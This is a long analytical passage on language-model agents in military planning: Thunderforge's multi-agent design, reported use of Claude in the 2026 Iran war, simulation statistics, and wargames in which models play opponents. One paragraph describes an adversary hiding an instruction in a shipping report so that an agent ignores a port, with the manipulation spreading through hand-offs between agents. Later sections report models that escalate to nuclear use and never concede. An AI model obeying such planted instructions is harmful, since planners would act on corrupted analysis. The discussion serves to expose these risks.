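- A depot 1,800 nautical miles away holds 4,000 tons of suitable supplies.
- One cargo ship can carry 2,500 tons. It takes two days to load and sails 360 nautical miles a day. The voyage would cost $2 million.
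- Ten transport aircraft can carry 25 tons each and can start on day 2. Each flight costs $100,000.
- The island's government allows landings only in daylight, which limits each aircraft to one round trip a day.
- A pilot who landed after the storm reported that the runway is usable.
- A port survey gives the pier's unloading rate as 1,000 tons a day.

The first course of action goes by sea. The ship loads on days 1 and 2, sails for five days and unloads on days 8 and 9. The second goes by air. Ten aircraft deliver 250 tons a day between them, so they need eight days and 80 flights, from day 2 to day 9. An agent or a junior officer could produce the comparison in a few minutes:

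| Criterion | By sea | By air |
|---|---|---|
| First supplies on the island | Day 8 | Day 2 |
| Tons delivered by the end of day 5 | 0 | 1,000 |
| All 2,000 tons delivered | Day 9 | Day 9 |
| Cost | $2 million | $8 million |
| Transport aircraft in use | None | All ten, for eight days |
| Main risk | Rough seas add a day | Losing two aircraft means missing the deadline |

There is no enemy here, so the wargame tests the options against delays and breakdowns. If rough seas delay the ship by a day, it still finishes on day 10. If two of the ten aircraft break down at the start, the other eight can deliver only 1,800 tons in the nine days available. Both options meet the deadline if all goes well, but the ship costs a quarter as much, leaves the aircraft free for other work and looks better able to cope with a setback. The natural recommendation is to go by sea, unless the commander gives heavy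 weight to early deliveries.

That recommendation depends on the unloading rate, but the port survey dates from January and the cyclone struck in June. If the storm knocked out the pier's cranes and crews have to bring the cargo ashore in small boats at 250 tons a day, only 750 tons will have landed by the end of day 10, and the last of the cargo will arrive on day 15. The table's arithmetic is correct, so checking it would not reveal the problem. The plan treats the January survey as current, and its author should have listed the pier's condition as an assumption during mission analysis.

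A reviewer could find this by checking the source and date of each important number. The audit trail the DIU wanted would help, provided it shows the survey's date as well as its title. Sensitivity analysis would help too. The ship has days 8, 9 and 10 to unload, so the sea option fails if the unloading rate falls below about 670 tons a day, only a third less than the survey's figure. But the analysis tests only the inputs someone chooses to vary. An agent that varied the ship's speed and the weather but not the pier's unloading rate would report that the sea option holds up well.

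If an agent drafted this plan, the officer reviewing it would see a tidy table and have to think of the pier unprompted. If an officer drafted it and an agent checked the sea movement, the agent might object that the survey is older than the storm, which the officer could confirm from the date. But the agent might also miss this, leaving the officers no better informed and possibly more confident.

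Once the staff knows about the pier, it can improve the plan. The depot holds enough to supply both the ship and the aircraft, so the ship can load on days 1 and 2 while the aircraft start flying on day 2, with engineers on the first flight to inspect the pier. That evening the commander can send the ship if the cranes work. If they don't, the aircraft can keep flying and still finish on time. The first day of flights costs $1 million, and the commander has to decide whether keeping both options open is worth that.

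## From chat assistants to groups of agents

Several kinds of software could have flagged the old port survey in the island relief plan. An officer could paste the plan into a chatbot and ask for its weak points. A program could check the date of every source document overnight. An agent could search for newer reports on the pier and recalculate the unloading time. Vendors tend to call all three "agents", but they work differently, and a planner has to check different things for each.

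### What counts as an agent

A chat assistant is a language model that answers one request at a time and leaves the next step to the user. An agent runs in a loop, taking one step after another and using tools. A tool is any other software the model can call, even a calculator. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that pass work to each other or to a coordinator. Each agent has its own instructions and its own context, which is all the text the model receives before it writes a reply.

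Chat assistants, scripts and agents differ in what determines the next step after a result comes back. With a chat assistant, the user decides. A script follows an order of steps that a programmer fixed in advance. In an agent, the model's output determines the next step.

By this test, a chatbot that searches documents is usually still a chat assistant. The software runs one search on the user's question and adds the passages it finds to the prompt, and the model answers from them. If the passages are out of date, the officer has to notice and ask again. If the model can read the results and run another search in different words, the chatbot becomes an agent with a single tool.

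A product's name doesn't reliably indicate whether it is an agent. Scale AI's *Donovan*, the product page for the company's military language-model platform, shows a sample under the heading "Agent Factory". The sample consists of a feed of world news events, a search of stored documents, a filter that reorders the results, and a language model that writes the answer. If every question passes through those four stages in that order, the sample is a chat assistant. The same page lists a tool for analyzing world events that uses several tools of its own and could be an agent.

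A fixed script that calls a language model isn't an agent, even if it runs unattended, because the programmer chose every step. For example, a script might send forty readiness reports to a model at six each morning, request a summary of each, then request one combined list and email it to the logistics section. The fixed steps make the script easy to test, but they also mean that if report 17 is a blank scan, the script will request a summary of it and carry on.

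A model that chooses its own tools is an agent if it also receives the result and can then choose again. A model that picks a calculator, gets a single number and replies has not run this loop.

Official and commercial definitions put more weight on independence. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (Friar and Payne, 2025), written for a Defense Department information center, describes agents as acting "with minimal human intervention". Scale AI's white paper *The Agentic Revolution in War* (January 2026) likewise defines agents as goal-driven systems with "some degree of autonomy". But independence depends on what a headquarters permits as well as on how the software works. An agent that needs an officer's approval before every tool call has very little independence, but it is still an agent because the model proposes each step.

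The word "agent" has another meaning in wargaming. In agent-based modeling, an older simulation technique, each simulated ship or unit follows its own rules, with no language model involved. Defense One (2025) reported that the DIU promised "interactive agent-based wargaming" from Thunderforge. That phrase could refer to the older technique, to language-model agents or to a mix of the two.

### One agent loop, step by step

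Scale AI's white paper describes four steps in each round of the loop: interpret, act, observe and update. For example, an officer might give an agent the plan to send the supplies to the island by ship, along with a document search tool and a calculator.

1. **Goal.** The officer writes: "Check whether the ship can deliver 2,000 tons by the end of day 10, and list anything that could prevent it."
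2. **Plan.** The model writes a short list of things to check, including the loading time, the sailing time and the unloading rate at the pier.
3. **Tool call.** The model writes a search request for the unloading rate in a format that the surrounding software recognizes. The software then runs the search.
4. **Result.** The software adds what it found to the model's context. It is the port survey, which gives 1,000 tons a day and dates from January.
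5. **Revision.** The context now contains the date of the survey and the date of the cyclone, which struck in June. The model changes its plan and searches for reports on the pier since the storm, but finds only the pilot's report on the runway. It then uses the calculator to work out the slowest rate that would still meet the deadline, about 670 tons a day.
6. **Stop.** The model reports that the plan works only if the pier can still handle 670 tons a day, that no document since the storm confirms this, and that engineers should inspect the pier.

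The revision is what makes the agent useful. A weaker model might search correctly, use the survey's figure to calculate correctly that the ship finishes on day 9, and stop. The loop gives the model a chance to connect the two dates but doesn't guarantee that it will.

It is also hard to decide when an agent should stop. An agent that finds no report on the pier could keep searching indefinitely, so designers usually limit the number of steps or the time. If the limit is too tight, the agent stops before it reaches the second search. On long tasks, an agent may also gradually depart from its original instructions, a problem Scale calls "instruction drift". The company says it counters this with set routines for managing the agent's memory.

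This loop is one of five layers in Scale's description of an agent. The others are the data that feeds the agent, its tools, the memory and coordination that keep track of its objectives, and testing. Testing isn't strictly part of an agent, but its inclusion reflects how hard agents are to test. A tester can check a chat assistant's answer against a known correct one. With an agent, the tester also has to check the steps it took, because an agent can reach the right answer through a search it had no permission to run.

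### Planning by chat

Before Thunderforge, software companies showed the military a simpler way to use language models in planning, in which an officer asked questions and the model answered. *Integrated AI* describes an early 2023 demonstration of Donovan. In a chat window, an operator asked to see ships departing from their usual patterns, then asked for courses of action for a surveillance problem in the Taiwan Strait. Donovan produced three, which included sending a P-3 Orion patrol aircraft to fly past and deploying undersea forces.

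Those were courses of action only in a loose sense. A planning staff would want to know whether a patrol aircraft was available, how long it would take to arrive and how the other side might react to it. A model can't determine any of that from general knowledge, and Wilcox and Pfaff found that Donovan was weak at reasoning about numbers and distances.

Palantir, a data-analysis company, connected the chat window to much more military data. It is the main contractor for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to analyze intelligence, and built the program's Maven Smart System. In November 2024 Palantir announced it would add Claude, Anthropic's language model, to software for US defense and intelligence agencies. NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* summarizes a Wired investigation of the company's demonstrations and of Pentagon records.

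In one demonstration, the system alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity in radar or satellite images. The analyst asks which unit it might be, and the chatbot suggests an armored battalion, based on the pattern of equipment. The analyst can then send a drone for more pictures and ask for courses of action. The chatbot proposes an airstrike, long-range artillery or a ground team, and the analyst can send these options to a commander for approval. After the commander chooses, the software generates routes for the troops and assigns equipment to jam enemy communications.

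For most of this exchange the analyst decides what to ask next, so the system works as a chat assistant with very good access to data. The last stage may involve an agent, but it is unclear from NDTV's account whether Claude plans the routes or passes the request to ordinary mapping software. This affects accuracy, because mapping software measures a route on the terrain, while a language model working alone produces a plausible description of one.

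The demonstration also deals with a much smaller problem than a theater plan. It involves one enemy battalion and a decision that might take an hour. Every option on the list uses force, so a commander who would rather keep watching has to think of that option without being prompted. Because Palantir chose the example to sell software, it doesn't show how often the chatbot would mistake a supply column for an armored battalion.

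### Claude in the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, and reports soon followed that the US military was using Claude. Their main point of agreement is that Claude was one part of the larger Maven Smart System. Defense One (2026) described this arrangement at Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, and corrected the impression that a chatbot was running operations there. RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, also reported that Maven integrated Claude and that US forces were using Maven in Iran.

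Claude's role inside Maven is less certain. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026), reported that Central Command used it for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Simulating battle scenarios is closest to what Thunderforge's planners want, but the phrase could mean anything from a written discussion of what Iran might do to a full computer simulation. Former officials and contractors who spoke anonymously to the BBC gave a more concrete account, which the Brazilian site Ubiratã Online relayed. They said analysts pulled up satellite images and drone footage in Maven and fed them to language models, which helped identify targets and wrote summaries for senior officers.

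*Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (The News, 2026) reports that The Washington Post linked the technology to the pace of the campaign, in which US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That figure measures the speed of the strikes, but not how many of the targets Claude helped find or how many the military had listed before the war.

Officials have confirmed less than this on the record. RTÉ reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said "advanced AI tools" could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, and that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. The phrase "advanced AI tools" does not identify Claude. In June the US government said the military had used a different model, xAI's Grok, in strikes on Iran, according to an AFP report in The Express Tribune, *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in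 strikes against Iran* (2026). The report also said the military's AI-assisted targeting program had initially run on Claude.

Even Anthropic may not know exactly how the military uses Claude. A Tomahawk missile killed 175 people at a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab, Defense One reported. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said he did not know what role Claude had played in a strike on an Iranian school, apparently the one in Minab. His statement neither confirms nor rules out a role for the model. A company whose model runs inside another firm's software on military networks may be unable to see what users ask it.

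The dispute over Claude also showed how hard it is to remove a model from military software. In late February Anthropic refused to give the government unrestricted access to its models, saying that nobody should use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Olson wrote that, hours before the strikes, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, but that removing it from the Pentagon's systems would take months. The BBC's sources said Iran-related operations still relied on it until about a week before the Pentagon announced the end of its use. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the BBC that this kind of integration makes removal slow and difficult.

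These reports are not evidence about Thunderforge, which serves two other commands, and none describes agents writing a theater plan. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) describes a more modest approach during the same war. Technical experts sat with staff at Transportation Command, which moves US forces and supplies around the world, and built dozens of prototype apps with them. An app that does one job is easier to check than a system that advises on a whole campaign.

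### The Thunderforge design

Thunderforge differs from the chat systems mainly because it divides the work among agents that cover different military domains. The agents examine a plan in parallel, according to the IEEE Spectrum article that beSpacific excerpted. Scale calls each one a digital staff officer. The agents then combine their analyses into what Dan Tadross of Scale calls "a more comprehensive view" for planners. INDOPACOM tried some of these functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025, three months after the award.

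The white paper also outlines a system with three layers. The top layer is an interface where a planner types a question in ordinary English. In the middle layer, agents turn the question into requests to simulation software and combine the results. The bottom layer contains the simulations, which the military has already validated. An agent can also read the results and start another run with different inputs, forming a loop like the one for the island's pier, with a simulator in place of the calculator.

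Operations research analysts currently set up these simulations and interpret the output. Scale wants planners to start runs themselves, which would free the analysts for harder problems. But the analysts know when a simulation does not apply to the question, for example because its model of a port assumes that the cranes work. Somebody will still have to make that judgment if agents handle the routine runs.

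Scale also says that it wants Thunderforge's agents to work on steps that need more judgment, such as developing courses of action. It doesn't mean them to speed up paperwork such as staff estimates and warning orders, because language models can already write those "with ease". This aim is narrower and more ambitious than that of the DIU's solicitation, which also asked for drafts of plans and orders. By January 2026 any staff could get drafting help from a general chat assistant, so Scale had a commercial reason to stress something else.

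The white paper describes both what exists and what Scale hopes to build, sometimes on the same page. The wording of its claims roughly indicates which parts existed at that time.

| Part of the design | How its builders described it | Likely state in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interface, agents and simulations in three layers | Present tense, with testing "underway" at both commands | Working prototype |
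| Link to SAFE-SiM, a simulation system from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | A future step in 2025; among the first tools for Thunderforge in 2026 | Partly built, or close to it |
| Thousands of simulations overnight | Future tense in Tadross and Jonker | Proposed |
| Access to all the Pentagon's modeling tools | "Eventually" | Proposed |
| Plans that update themselves from live sensor data | "Not yet a capability" | Proposed |

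Elsewhere in the paper, Scale calls agentic systems "mature applied technologies ready for immediate use". The paper's more cautious passages deserve more weight because they are about specific functions.

Several facts that would help outsiders judge the design are not public, including how many agents there are, which staff role each one covers, and what happens when two of them disagree. The last matters most. If the logistics agent objects to a landing that the maritime agent supports, the software could show the planner both positions, or it could merge them into a paragraph that calls the landing feasible with some logistical risk. A planner who reads only that paragraph may never learn about the objection.

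### Why divide the work, and what it costs

One agent with every tool could in principle do the whole job. The best reason to use several is that there is so much to read. The packets in *MA-Bench* were long even though they covered only mission analysis, and a real theater plan involves far more reading. An agent that reads only fuel and port reports has a shorter context, so it is less likely to overlook the survey's date among thousands of other details. The agents can also work in parallel, as the sections of a human staff do.

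Dividing the work also lets designers match models to tasks. A sample screen on the Donovan page compares a small model with a large one. The small model had a higher hallucination rate, 0.24 against 0.14, but it answered nearly all requests within 1.4 seconds, against 2.1 for the large one. Those numbers may be only an illustration, but the trade-off is real. A designer might use the small model to sort reports and the large one to judge a landing. A system that draws on several suppliers could also replace one of them more easily, and Maven's experience with Claude is a strong reason to build it that way.

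Security is another reason to use groups of agents. Scale says a central coordinator should give each agent access only to what its task requires. An agent drafting an annex for an ally would then have no access to top secret reports that it might otherwise quote.

Most of these arguments come from engineering logic, and Scale, which makes several of them, sells the resulting product. A fair test would give one agent and a group of agents the same models, tools, documents and computing time, and have experienced planners grade the plans without knowing which were made by the group. Scale recommends that the Pentagon compare planning staffs that use agents with staffs that do not, which would show whether agents help a staff but not whether six agents do better than one.

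The first problem with using more agents is the hand-offs between them. Six agents that can all message each other have 15 possible pairs, and twelve have 66. A coordinator cuts this to one link per agent, but the other agents then receive only what the coordinator passes on. In the island example, a port agent might report "1,000 tons a day, from a survey that predates the storm". If the coordinator shortens this to "port capacity 1,000 tons a day", the sea agent calculates correctly from a figure that may be out of date, and every later step uses the result without the warning.

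Agreement between agents can also mislead. If the air agent and the logistics agent both conclude that the runway is usable, a planner might take this as two confirmations, even though both relied on the same pilot's report. Agents that run on the same model may also miss the same problems. Using different models helps with this, unless they all rely on the same faulty document.

A number gets harder to trace to its source each time one agent passes it to another. Scale says its testers log every message, decision and change of state during a simulation run, and a planner would need the same record to find where the survey's date was dropped. But a log of messages shows only what each agent passed on. Scale concedes that the reasoning of AI models is still opaque in most cases, and that a convincing explanation can hide error or manipulation. This corrects its own Donovan page, which offers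 users "transparent detailed reasoning" as a way to understand how an agent reached an answer.

An opponent can also exploit the hand-offs, for example by hiding an instruction to ignore a certain port in a shipping report that an agent will read. Scale warns that language models do not reliably separate instructions from data. In a group, the agent that read the report passes its conclusion to others that never saw the hidden instruction, so they are even less likely to catch the manipulation.

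### Staffs built around agents

If agents can do much of what the J2, J4 and J5 sections do, a headquarters could give its existing sections better software or reorganize itself around the software. Scale AI favors reorganizing. Its white paper traces today's staff sections to Napoleon's army and predicts that agents will be able to perform many of their functions, with commanders "on the loop", supervising without approving each step. *Beyond Linear Planning*, an article from Marine Corps University, also argues that multi-agent systems will change how officers think about operations as well as how fast they plan.

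The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, took up the same question in a July 2025 report that The Republic of Agora (2025) appears to reprint. Its main recommendation is a multiyear program of experiments. The CDAO would build on an existing series of Pentagon exercises, running repeated wargames in which differently organized staffs face the same threat. Congress would receive a report every year. The proposal is useful because it treats the design of a staff as something to test. One staff might keep its sections and give each an agent, while another might replace the sections with small teams that each supervise several agents. If both planned against the same blockade, the Pentagon could see which noticed more problems.

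CSIS also wants Congress to pay for secure computing that can keep agents running while an enemy attacks the networks, and for an independent study of how much computing the military needs. Groups of agents make this more urgent because each agent makes its own requests to a model, and a staff that has reorganized around them cannot easily go back to its old way of working when the connection fails. It makes sense for the study to be independent because the companies that supply agents would profit from a high estimate.

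Scale wants the Pentagon to move faster. It recommends turning successful prototypes into permanent, funded programs while commands try out agents in large wargames. But funding a program tends to fix its design, because a command that has bought a system of agents and retrained its officers will find it hard to act on a later wargame that favors a different kind of staff. The argument for speed is that China is building similar systems, so spending several years on experiments is also risky. The Pentagon could reduce that risk by running the first comparisons at INDOPACOM and EUCOM, which already have the prototype.

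The strongest objection to replacing staff sections with agents is that the sections do more than process information. A J4 officer who says that a port cannot support a landing stakes a professional reputation on the claim, can phone the port to check, and will have to explain any mistake. Software has no such stake, so responsibility passes to whoever supervises it. Scale accepts part of this objection in another paper, writing that "AI is unreliable without humans" and calling for more training across the force.

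CSIS recommends that military schools teach officers to coordinate agents and write prompts, but supervising agents also draws on planning experience. Today's planners can spot a doubtful port estimate partly because they spent years writing such estimates themselves. If agents take over that work, the officers who supervise them in ten years will have had much less practice. Staff colleges could make up for some of this by having students work through a plan by hand before they see what the agents produce.

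## Testing courses of action in simulated war

Before a commander chooses a course of action, the staff has to find out whether it would work, no matter who drafted it. Officers do this by wargaming, which Scale AI calls one of the most consequential steps in planning. According to its white paper, staffs in a crisis often drop rigorous modeling first, because the tools need specialists, can take days to run and produce results that are hard to interpret.

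On the day of the award, Breaking Defense reported that Thunderforge would run "AI wargames" of alternative courses of action. A wargame requires calculating what happens when forces meet, such as how many missiles get past a base's defenses, and deciding what the opponent does, such as whether to fire at that base. Computers have calculated combat results for decades, but language models began to play the opponent only in the last few years, and the evidence on how well they do it is much weaker.

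### From a written plan to a simulation

A staff usually receives a course of action as a few paragraphs and a sketch on a map, but a simulation needs exact inputs. Suppose a staff plans to send twelve refueling aircraft to a forward base as soon as intelligence warns of an attack. An agent has to turn that plan into a file that lists the aircraft, the base's location, its defenses, the flight time and the event that starts the move. The simulator then calculates the flights, radar detections and missile intercepts, using random numbers where chance matters. The agent reads the output, which may have thousands of rows, and writes a short summary for the planner.

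A physics-based simulation uses equations to calculate, for example, a missile's path or the distance at which a radar detects an aircraft. A rule-based one uses simpler rules, such as a fixed chance that an interceptor hits its target. Many military simulations mix the two. One public example is AFSIM, a government-owned framework that Pentagon analysts and engineers use to build scenarios. DSIAC (2023), a Defense Department information center, describes how developers can extend AFSIM with their own plug-ins. Two offices that both run AFSIM may therefore have different models of the same radar.

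A simulator can stop some of a language model's mistakes. Goodman, the DIU's Thunderforge lead, gave the example of a convincing plan that sends a warship through Australia, according to the article beSpacific excerpted. A simulator with an accurate map would reject that route.

The simulator would not reject an input that is possible but wrong. If the plan has the refueling aircraft leave when the warning comes, but the agent enters them as already gone, the simulator will correctly calculate the outcome of a different, safer plan. The planner, who sees only the summary, has no way to notice the error. The software could show the inputs in plain words and wait for the planner to confirm them, but a planner working without a simulation analyst may not know which inputs matter.

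### SAFE-SiM

The first simulator Scale named for Thunderforge is SAFE-SiM, the Secure Advanced Framework for Simulation and Modeling. In August 2020, DARPA awarded $10.1 million to Radiance Technologies and $9.1 million to Cole Engineering Services for work on it, according to Defense News' *DARPA awards contracts for advancing modeling and simulation capabilities* (2020). DARPA wanted a simulation that the government would own and control, and that would cover every military domain and run faster than real time. It also wanted the simulation to work at mission level, modeling many units in an operation together rather than a single aircraft or duel.

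DARPA started the program because older simulations tend to cover one mission area each. They handle the links between cyber, space, air, ground and sea operations poorly, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Radiance Technologies to refine faster-than-real-time simulation and modeling for evolving military CONOPS*. Building a mission-level scenario in them also takes a long time and special training, which supports Scale's complaint about the existing tools. SAFE-SiM should let users build scenarios quickly through a simpler interface. It should also accept data from several classification levels, up to special access programs that only a few people may know about, and adjust its results to the person reading them. Including classified data matters for accuracy, because a simulation that leaves out a secret weapon may give the wrong answer about a battle in which the weapon would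 be used.

SAFE-SiM was still a research project in the autumn of 2026. Defense Daily listed a $49.3 million contract for Radiance to carry out a fourth phase, due to finish in November 2026. The government committed $2.4 million of this when it awarded the contract.

SAFE-SiM's simpler interface serves the same goal as Thunderforge's agents. If planners learn to run SAFE-SiM directly, the agents would add less than Scale's comparison with the older tools suggests. A trial could measure how much the agents add by giving one group of planners SAFE-SiM alone and another group SAFE-SiM with agents.

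Scale's claims about the number of simulations vary. Tadross and Jonker wrote of thousands overnight. The white paper mentions "thousands or even hundreds of thousands of permutations" in its chapter on planning and millions in its foreword. Whether thousands overnight is realistic depends on how much faster than real time the simulator runs. If it runs a hundred times faster, a ten-day campaign takes 2.4 hours. A thousand runs would then need 2,400 hours of computing, which 200 machines could finish in 12 hours. That is feasible for a large data center but harder for a headquarters that has lost its connection to one.

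The claims also do not clearly distinguish repeating a simulation from changing it. A staff can run one course of action a thousand times with the same inputs to see how much chance affects the result, or run a thousand variants once each to see how much the result depends on the plan and the assumptions.

### What a thousand runs can show

If a simulator runs one course of action 1,000 times and the plan succeeds in 620, its estimated chance of success is 62%. A second batch of 1,000 runs would probably give a slightly different number. Statisticians estimate this sampling error as √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of runs. Here that is √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points. Doubling it gives the usual 95% margin of about 3 points either way, so the plan's long-run success rate in the simulator probably lies between 59% and 65%.

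Halving the margin of error takes four times as many runs. The margin is almost 10 percentage points with 100 runs, about 1 point with 10,000, and about 0.3 with 100,000.

The margin of error matters most when a staff compares options. If a second course of action succeeds in 590 of 1,000 runs, it trails the first by 3 points, but the margin of error on the difference is about 4 points, so the lead could be due to chance. With 10,000 runs of each, a 3-point lead would be convincing.

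Agents that generate many options also create a risk that the top-ranked one was merely lucky. If fifty variants of a plan all have a true success rate of 62% and each is run 1,000 times, the luckiest will succeed in about 65% of its runs, and ranking software will put it first as if it were better. The staff can guard against this with little extra computation by running the winner again with fresh random numbers and using only the second result.

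This arithmetic doesn't help if the simulation contains a wrong assumption. In a fictional example, a staff has to protect its refueling aircraft from a missile attack. It can put them all at one defended base, where the enemy will fire four missiles and the plan succeeds only if interceptors stop all four. Or it can spread them over three small airfields that the enemy's missiles cannot reach. Each small field has a 50% chance of getting its fuel on time, and the plan needs fuel at two or more of them, so this option has a 50% chance of success.

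The single base depends on how often an interceptor stops a missile. At 89%, the chance of stopping all four is 0.89 multiplied by itself four times, or about 63%, so 620 successes in 1,000 runs would be an ordinary result. A different interceptor rate gives a different winner:

| Chance that an interceptor stops one missile | One defended base succeeds | Three small airfields succeed |
|---|---|---|
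| 95% | 81% | 50% |
| 89% | 63% | 50% |
| 84% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 41% | 50% |

If the 89% came from peacetime tests and the true figure in war is 80%, the ranking reverses. Running the simulation 100,000 times at 89% would give an estimated success rate of 63%, with a margin of error of a fraction of a point, for a plan whose true success rate is 41%.

Scale says its tools will give planners "confidence-bound" courses of action, which presumably means results with a range attached. A range based only on the number of runs would be 59% to 65% here. Also allowing for interceptor rates between 80% and 95% would widen it to 41% to 81%, which reflects what the staff knows much better.

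Running a simulation many times is therefore most useful for the sensitivity analysis that the DIU asked for. In this example, an agent could test twenty interceptor success rates overnight and report that the single base is better only above 84%. The commander can then ask the air defense officers whether they trust their interceptors to do better than that, and the officers may have evidence the simulation left out.

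### Software as referee and opponent

The example also assumed that the enemy fires four missiles. If it fires eight, the single base succeeds only 39% of the time, even with enough interceptors for all eight. The enemy chooses how many missiles to fire, and that choice can't be calculated from the equations for a missile's flight. In a staff wargame, an intelligence officer usually makes the choice for the enemy. The Washington Times (2025) quoted a DIU statement that Thunderforge's agents would "simulate wargaming and planning scenarios", but that wording doesn't specify whether an agent, a fixed script or an officer plays the enemy.

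*Shall We Play a Game?*, by Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, reviews 100 works on AI in wargames and sorts the games by how much freedom they give the players and the adjudicator, the referee who decides what each move achieves. In chess, both follow fixed rules, which suits older search programs. In a seminar game, officers can propose anything they can describe, and an expert judges the result. Language models have made it possible to automate parts of such games.

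An agent playing the enemy inside a physics-based simulation would choose its own moves, and the simulation would determine the results by fixed rules. Meta's Cicero program is the most encouraging precedent for this. It matched strong human players at *Diplomacy*, a board game in which players negotiate in ordinary language but move their pieces by fixed rules. Matlin and colleagues caution that success in games with fixed scoring may not carry over to messier situations. For instance, a simulator can calculate whether a missile hits a runway, but it probably has no rule for whether an ally will close its airfields after the first attack.

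NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, which runs exercises for the alliance from Stavanger in Norway, tested language models in a game called *Frontlines of Rasputitsa* on 28 November 2025. The models gave rulings, helped players, ran whole factions and generated scenarios. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes three phases. First, the AI played a complete game alone and told a coherent story but made "critical procedural failures". Next, it assisted human players, explaining the rules well but applying them inaccurately. The staff then rewrote the rules in a structured format, and the AI followed them much better.

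The Centre announced these results without scores, player numbers or the names of the models, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Some of it may reflect the staff's practice in the earlier phases. Still, it is fairly clear that a planning tool such as Thunderforge should leave the rules to a conventional simulator, because a fluent account of a battle does not show that the software followed the rules of the game.

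The US Army War College went further in using a language model as a referee. In War Room, its online journal, Thomas Spahr and two colleagues describe a three-day student game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The faculty had a model compare the two teams' written plans and recommend an outcome. At first they gave it no criteria, and it produced three, including the balance between risk and decisiveness. Faculty members decided the results of large battles themselves, and the model supplied the losses.

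In one report produced this way, about 70% of two amphibious brigades were lost in a landing. A planner could easily mistake that figure for a simulator's result, but a language model wrote it after reading the scenario book and the faculty's decision. A plausible number is good enough for teaching, and the faculty judged the game a success after editing out the hallucinations. Software used to test a real plan would have to label each number as calculated by a simulator or written by a language model, so that officers know which ones to trust.

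### An AI-played Russia

In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute tested a language model as the opponent in a wargame. Fifteen defense attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries played NATO, and an off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT played Russia for five turns. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the scenario, in which a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort anchors in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. The prompt assigned weights to Russian institutions and goals and penalized escalation. After the game, the players and four outside experts on Russia judged how realistic ChatGPT's moves were.

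They found the AI's portrayal of Russia coherent and often familiar. When Norway tried to board the platform, Russia blocked the way with armed coast guard vessels, protested to the United Nations, banned Arctic oil exports and released staged footage of the boarding. That response divided the NATO players between those who wanted to keep pressing and those who feared losing the public argument. Exposing such disagreements is useful to a staff even if the real Russia would have acted differently.

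The experts mainly complained that the simulated Russia was too rational. It never made a nuclear threat, and it raised the pressure in measured steps, whereas they expected sudden and disproportionate moves. Its actions also went smoothly, without the supply problems and bad internal reporting that have hampered real Russian operations. A plan might therefore look safer than it is, because the simulated enemy does nothing reckless, or worse than it is, because that enemy makes no mistakes.

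The model also got facts wrong. It offered Poland better terms on Russian liquefied gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland, and it based a "safety zone" on a maritime treaty that does not provide for one. A gamemaster checked each move for obvious errors, but the gas offer still reached the players, and the Latvian attaché, not the gamemaster, spotted the problem with the treaty.

Wolfe attributes much of the opponent's caution to the prompt, which penalized escalation and had no setting for brinkmanship. The opponent's character was thus a chosen input, like the interceptor rate. This was one game with one prompt, and no human team played Russia for comparison, so it shows that such an opponent can be useful in a discussion but not how accurate it is.

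### When simulated opponents escalate

Other researchers have found the opposite problem, starting with two studies from 2024. In the first, summarized in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries. Most models escalated, some entered arms races, and a few games ended in nuclear use. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern. In the second, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human national security experts in a US–China crisis. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the models were more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to changes in the scenario and took little account of differences between opponents. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

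Payne, a scholar at King's College London, tested newer models in a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, each side announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side made nuclear threats or displays in every game. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%.

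The simulated wars escalated to all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe option, but a random accident in the game escalated it to all-out nuclear war. Payne added these accidents to imitate mistakes and miscommunication.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, whose other details may have contributed. The finding still matters for military planning because a wargame normally covers a fixed number of days, and the model playing the opponent may be given that limit in its prompt. Planners could see the simulated enemy use nuclear weapons on the last day and conclude that their own plan was too dangerous, when the time limit was the cause.

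No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any of them took was returning to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices. Many military plans, especially peacetime campaigns meant to deter, aim to persuade the opponent to back down. A simulated opponent that never concedes would make all those plans look like failures.

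In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues at CSIS and Scale AI published a benchmark of 151 written scenarios. Of these, 76 concern escalation in a crisis, and the rest concern arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing which country has to decide and adding sentences about the stakes. Eight models answered every prompt five times by recommending one option from a list, which gave about 380,000 answers.

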